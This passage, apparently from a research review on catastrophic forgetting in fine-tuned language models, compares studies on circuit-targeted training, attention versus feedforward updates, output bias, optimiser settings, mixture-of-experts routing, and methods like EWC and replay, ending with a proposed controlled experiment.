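Unlike freezing the old task's circuit, training only the new task's circuit freezes almost the whole model, so its success doesn't show which part needed protection. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), forgetting depended on how much of the model was frozen. Models with 86.5% or 93% of their parameters frozen still behaved much like fully fine-tuned ones, and forgetting came close to LoRA's low level only when nearly all parameters were frozen.

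### Training only the heads of a circuit

In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) tested circuit-targeted supervised fine-tuning (CT-SFT), which trains only the attention heads of a circuit and the weights of the model's rescaling steps. The old task was judging the sentiment of Indonesian texts, and the new task was doing the same in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau, using 25 to 100 examples from the NusaX dataset.

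Ordinary reviews and comments have no obvious altered version to use in a circuit search, so the researchers averaged each head's activation over equal numbers of examples with each label. They treated the difference from this average as the head's response to a particular text, and traced its effect on the output:

$$R = \beta(y_{\text{correct}}) - \text{mean of } \beta(y) \text{ over the other labels},$$

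where $\beta(y)$ is the effect on the logit of label $y$. If a head adds 0.9 to the logit of the correct label and 0.4 and 0.2 to the other two, its score is 0.6. The search starts at the output, selects the heads with the highest scores, and then looks for earlier heads that contribute to those. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it found a circuit of about 63 of the model's 512 heads. Ablating them lowered accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, compared with 14% for random heads outside the circuit.

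CT-SFT trains the old task's circuit, so it does the opposite of protecting it. The researchers' controls come closer to a test of protection. They trained equally many heads from outside the circuit, which left the circuit's own heads unchanged. The results are averages over the four languages, the different numbers of examples and four repetitions:

| Parts trained | Sentiment in the new languages | Sentiment in Indonesian | Emotions | Topics |
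|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.8% | 73.5% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Circuit heads (CT-SFT) | 54.4% | 69.5% | 40.2% | 69.3% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6% | 70.3% | 36.1% | 64.3% |
| Heads with scores near zero | 50.5% | 65.5% | 39.4% | 58.7% |
| Heads with negative scores | 53.2% | 69.7% | 32.9% | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 50.3% | 73.0% | 41.1% | 48.5% |
| Whole model | 55.3% | 62.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% |

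The circuit-damage hypothesis predicts that accuracy on Indonesian sentiment will fall most when training changes the circuit's heads. Training random heads outside the circuit preserved only 0.8 points more accuracy than training the circuit's heads, or about three of the 400 test questions. Training the heads with scores near zero reduced accuracy more than training the circuit did, so keeping the circuit's heads fixed was not enough to protect the ability.

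This is weak evidence against the hypothesis because the new task needed the same function as the old one. Sentiment examples in Javanese may reinforce the Indonesian circuit, much as two-name sentences strengthened the circuit in GPT-2 small. The rescaling weights also complicate the comparison. When the researchers trained the circuit's heads without them, accuracy on Indonesian was 71.9%, so more than half of the four-point loss occurred only when training also changed the rescaling weights.

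The comparison with full fine-tuning is even weaker evidence about circuits. Full fine-tuning updated about 42 times as many parameters with the same learning rate, and the researchers did not search for the best settings for each method. It seems to have damaged the model more generally, as perplexity on Indonesian Wikipedia (a measure of how badly the model predicts the text) rose from 14 to 136.

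Nur'aini and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to judge whether one sentence follows from another, first in English and then in other languages. English accuracy fell from 74.4% to 72.0% when they trained the circuit, and to 73.3% on average when they trained heads outside it. The difference is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if training the circuit damaged it. Full fine-tuning reduced English accuracy to 42.0%, but it also lowered accuracy in the new languages from 62.6% to 39.5%, so the model also failed to learn the new task.

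### Retraining attention or feedforward layers

In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues at the University of Illinois (2025) selected parts of the model by type, without looking for a circuit. They trained image-and-text models on five tasks in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in images and reading clocks. They measured forgetting on eight other benchmarks.

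The feedforward layers in these models have three weight matrices of equal size. The gate and up matrices together act as the neurons' keys, and the down matrix contains their values. The researchers compared training all three matrices with training only the keys. The table gives changes in percentage points:

| Parts trained | New tasks, LLaVA-OneVision | Old benchmarks, LLaVA-OneVision | Old benchmarks, LLaVA-NeXT | Old benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL |
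|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 | −32.0 | −17.5 |
| Attention | +24.9 | −0.6 | −7.7 | +0.6 |
| Feedforward layers | +31.1 | −15.7 | −16.3 | −10.9 |
| Gate and up matrices only | +30.5 | −2.1 | −8.7 | −4.6 |

Known circuits consist largely of attention heads, but training every attention head in the language model caused little forgetting in two of the three models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that forgetting mainly comes from damaged attention heads. Still, the benchmarks measure broad abilities and could miss damage to a specific one. For example, Lee, Sohn and Lee found that training only the value matrices preserved in-context learning better than full fine-tuning did.

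In LLaVA-OneVision, freezing the down matrix prevented about 87% of the forgetting caused by training the feedforward layers, with almost no loss of learning. This suggests that changing what neurons output causes more forgetting than changing when they activate. However, the main comparison has no control that freezes the gate or up matrix instead and trains the other two, so part of the benefit could come from training a third fewer feedforward weights.

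### Forgetting as a bias in the output

Zhu and colleagues argue that much of this forgetting is a shift in the output distribution. For example, a model trained to count becomes more likely to produce numbers even when it should describe a picture. To measure this shift, they had the model write captions, at each position recorded the highest probability it gave to any number word, and averaged these probabilities.

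Training the feedforward layers on counting sharply increased the number bias, while training only attention left it near its original level. Across methods and training steps, the bias had a rank correlation of 0.84 with forgetting. The captions also suggest a bias, since after feedforward training the model still recognised objects but turned descriptions into counts, as in "There are 2 photos in the photo". The model recovered some of its loss on the old benchmarks when it was then trained on another specialised task.

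This would be circuit disuse, with a preference for the new kind of answer outweighing the old circuits. VentureBeat quoted the researchers as saying that what looks like forgetting "is actually bias in the output distribution". The paper's current version says more cautiously that this is often the case. The correlation alone would also fit circuit damage, because bias and damage could both increase as training continues. The recovery is stronger evidence of disuse, since questions about medical images are unlikely to teach a model to read charts again.

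The researchers also tried learning without forgetting, which penalizes a model for moving away from the previous model's output probabilities. Training all the feedforward weights with this penalty largely preserved the old abilities and kept the number bias low. The penalty may have protected circuits indirectly, but the result shows that researchers can reduce forgetting without deciding in advance which components to protect.

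### When freezing prevents learning

Attention-only training worked well for new skills, but it may protect knowledge by preventing the model from learning new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before this training.

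| Parts trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feedforward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention | 1.0% | 93.1% |

The attention-only model kept its old facts but learned almost none of the new ones, so the last column alone is not good evidence that training only attention protects against forgetting. When the researchers trained the whole model only on facts it already knew, its accuracy on the other known facts was 95.8%. Avoiding new facts was therefore enough to avoid the loss.

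A method called self-distillation allowed the model to learn without forgetting as much. The researchers first trained it for one epoch on known facts and saved a copy. They then continued the training with a penalty for diverging from that copy's output probabilities:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{saved}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The decline in old facts from their peak fell from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts.

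Kaplan and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting by teaching the model invented facts about entities with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random identifiers. Realistic names caused forgetting that increased sharply with the number of facts, while random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million facts. These results fit interference between similar representations, as in Masip and colleagues' theory, better than general damage to the circuit that recalls facts, which both kinds of name should put at risk. The amount of learning alone can't explain the loss, because learning a million facts with random identifiers must also change many weights.

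### A matched test of where forgetting occurs

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) used a matched control, which most of these studies lack, though for groups of weights instead of circuits. They trained six models on Korean text and froze equally large groups of weights in different parts of the model. They mainly targeted the output embeddings, the rows of the unembedding matrix used to compute each token's logit, and selected the output weights with the smallest typical gradients.

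Freezing these weights prevented 31–51% of the forgetting in five of the models, while freezing the same number of weights in the attention and feedforward layers prevented 0.4–12%. The exception was the smallest model, which collapsed at the learning rate used. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, freezing random rows of the output embeddings prevented only 12% of the forgetting, so the choice of weights within the matrix mattered too.

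The explanation involves the optimiser. When a token never occurs in the new text, each training step slightly lowers its logit. The gradient is small but keeps pointing in a similar direction, and Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size:

$$\text{step} = \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\hat m$ is the average gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is its typical size, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$. If a weight's gradient is always $10^{-7}$, its step is about 91% of the full learning rate $\eta$. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ reduces that step to 0.1% of $\eta$, while a weight with a gradient of $10^{-5}$ would still take a step of 9%.

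Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ only for the output embeddings. In seven of eight settings, this prevented 39–68% of the forgetting, mostly without reducing what the model learned. The protected weights are part of the final readout that all abilities share, not a circuit for one ability, and much of the forgetting came from changes to that readout.

Where forgetting occurred depended on the training data. With English instructions, which contain little new vocabulary, freezing the output embeddings prevented at most 12% of the forgetting. Freezing the feedforward layers prevented 28–45%, but reduced learning by 4–15%. Differences in training data may also explain why two studies disagree about early layers. Zheng and colleagues found that freezing the bottom layers substantially reduced forgetting in task-alignment experiments, while Han and colleagues found that it increased forgetting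 and reduced learning when they trained Qwen on Korean.

Their attempts to undo the change after training recovered less than 5% of the loss. They attribute this to other changes in the same matrix that had compensated for the drift, and removing one without the other did not help. A failed recovery test may therefore be weak evidence of whether protection would have worked.

### Attention heads in mixture-of-experts models

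A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces a feedforward layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This should reduce forgetting because different tasks can use different experts. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that attention undermines this separation.

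The outputs of all the attention heads combine into one vector before they reach the router. Tokens with different combinations of properties, such as subject area and position, can therefore end up at the same expert. The researchers found that different combinations tended to produce unrelated gradients, so training on one does little to preserve another. They measured the mixing at each route, or choice of expert, as

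$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c p(c)^2},$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of the route's old-task tokens with combination $c$. Four equally common combinations give a value of 4. If one accounts for 70% of the tokens and the others for 10% each, the value is about 1.9. Routes with more mixing showed larger increases in loss on old tasks.

The proposed remedy, MH-MoE, divides the vector into slices and gives each slice its own router and experts. It was tested on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes classifying opinions and completing code. In Qwen3-0.6B, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 4.5 points with MH-MoE and 11.2 with an ordinary mixture of experts. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3-8B, where the declines were 5.1 and 5.5 points.

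MH-MoE also allows many more combinations of experts, so the researchers built an ordinary mixture with a similar number of parameters and 65,780 possible combinations, compared with 65,536 in MH-MoE. The ordinary mixture's scores fell by 9.3 points. The larger number of combinations therefore accounts for about 2 of the 6.7 points gained in the smaller model, and the remaining 4.8 points depend on how the model routes tokens.

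This control supports the benefit of separate routing more than it supports the claim about attention heads. Each head can write to every dimension of the residual stream, so a slice of that vector does not necessarily contain the output of particular heads. The remedy reduces how often different kinds of tokens train the same weights, which fits the theory of gradient interference, but it does not identify or freeze an old task's circuit.

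### Methods that need no circuit

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects weights according to their importance to old data:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

$F_i$ estimates how sensitive the model's old predictions are to weight $i$. If two weights with $F_i$ values of 10 and 0.1 each move by 0.1, the first adds 100 times as much to the penalty. Training with this penalty tests whether protecting important weights is enough to prevent forgetting, but not whether those weights form a circuit.

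Gradient projection removes the part of a training step that would harm the old task. In the earlier example, the old gradient was (1, 2) and the new gradient was (−3, 1). Changing the new gradient to (−2.8, 1.4) makes the dot product zero, so a small step no longer increases the old loss. GEM does this using stored examples from earlier tasks. The related method O-LoRA trains each task's LoRA matrices in directions at right angles to those of earlier tasks.

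Chen and colleagues compared these methods on TRACE. The table shows the average change on earlier tasks, in percentage points:

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter for all tasks | −19.0 | −7.3 |
| EWC | −12.3 | −7.5 |
| GEM | −12.4 | −6.4 |
| O-LoRA | −8.1 | −5.4 |
| MH-MoE | −4.5 | −5.1 |

EWC helped the smaller model but not the larger one. It also did little in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where EWC, LoRA and two other ways of limiting weight changes left accuracy on old facts at 78–84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. EWC may have been at a disadvantage there because the researchers did not have the original training data and had to estimate each weight's importance from a sample of known facts.

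Replay mixes old examples into the new data. Han and colleagues found that 1% replay prevented 28% of the forgetting in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 38% in OLMo-2-1B. Adding their change to the optimiser raised these figures to 80% and 74%. Replay trains the model to keep producing the old answers, so it can preserve an ability even if the circuit behind that ability changes.

*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) describes another option, which is to add new weights and, in one version, freeze the original ones. The model kept its old knowledge almost perfectly, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the original material to near zero when the new task was very different from it. The new weights could still have overridden the frozen circuits, but evidently rarely did. However, freezing all the original weights can't show which of them needed protection.

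Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov also proposes a projection method for protecting circuits and reports preserving up to 94.2% of earlier abilities, but the doubts about the paper's other figures apply to this one too.

### The missing control

None of these studies froze the circuit behind an ability that fine-tuning would otherwise destroy, trained the rest of the model, and compared the result with freezing a matched random set of components. Nur'aini and colleagues came closest, but they either trained the whole model or froze most of it, and never froze the circuit alone. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that assigning different attention heads to different tasks reduces forgetting. It ranks heads by their gradients, which indicate how much training them would help, so the heads assigned to a task may not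 be the ones that carry it out.

A decisive experiment would need a circuit already tested in the original model and a fine-tuning dataset known to harm the ability that the circuit supports. Researchers would freeze the circuit in one copy of the model and random sets of components in several others. The random sets should match the circuit in size, layer, type of component and typical activity. In another copy, researchers would freeze the weights that EWC identifies as most important. They would then compare how much each copy had forgotten at the same level of performance on the new task.

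Earlier layers could still change the frozen circuit's inputs, so researchers should patch the original inputs back in. If the circuit then produces its original output but the model still answers incorrectly, later components must have stopped using that output or begun to override it. Researchers should also test the ability with several prompts.

The circuit must be small enough to compare with a random set of the same number of heads outside it. The science circuit in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* contained 297 of 576 heads, which leaves only 279. The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B has only 72 of 1,024 heads and would be more suitable, but none of the three fine-tuned models that Prakash and colleagues examined had lost the ability to track entities. Researchers would first have to find a dataset that makes the model forget how to do this.
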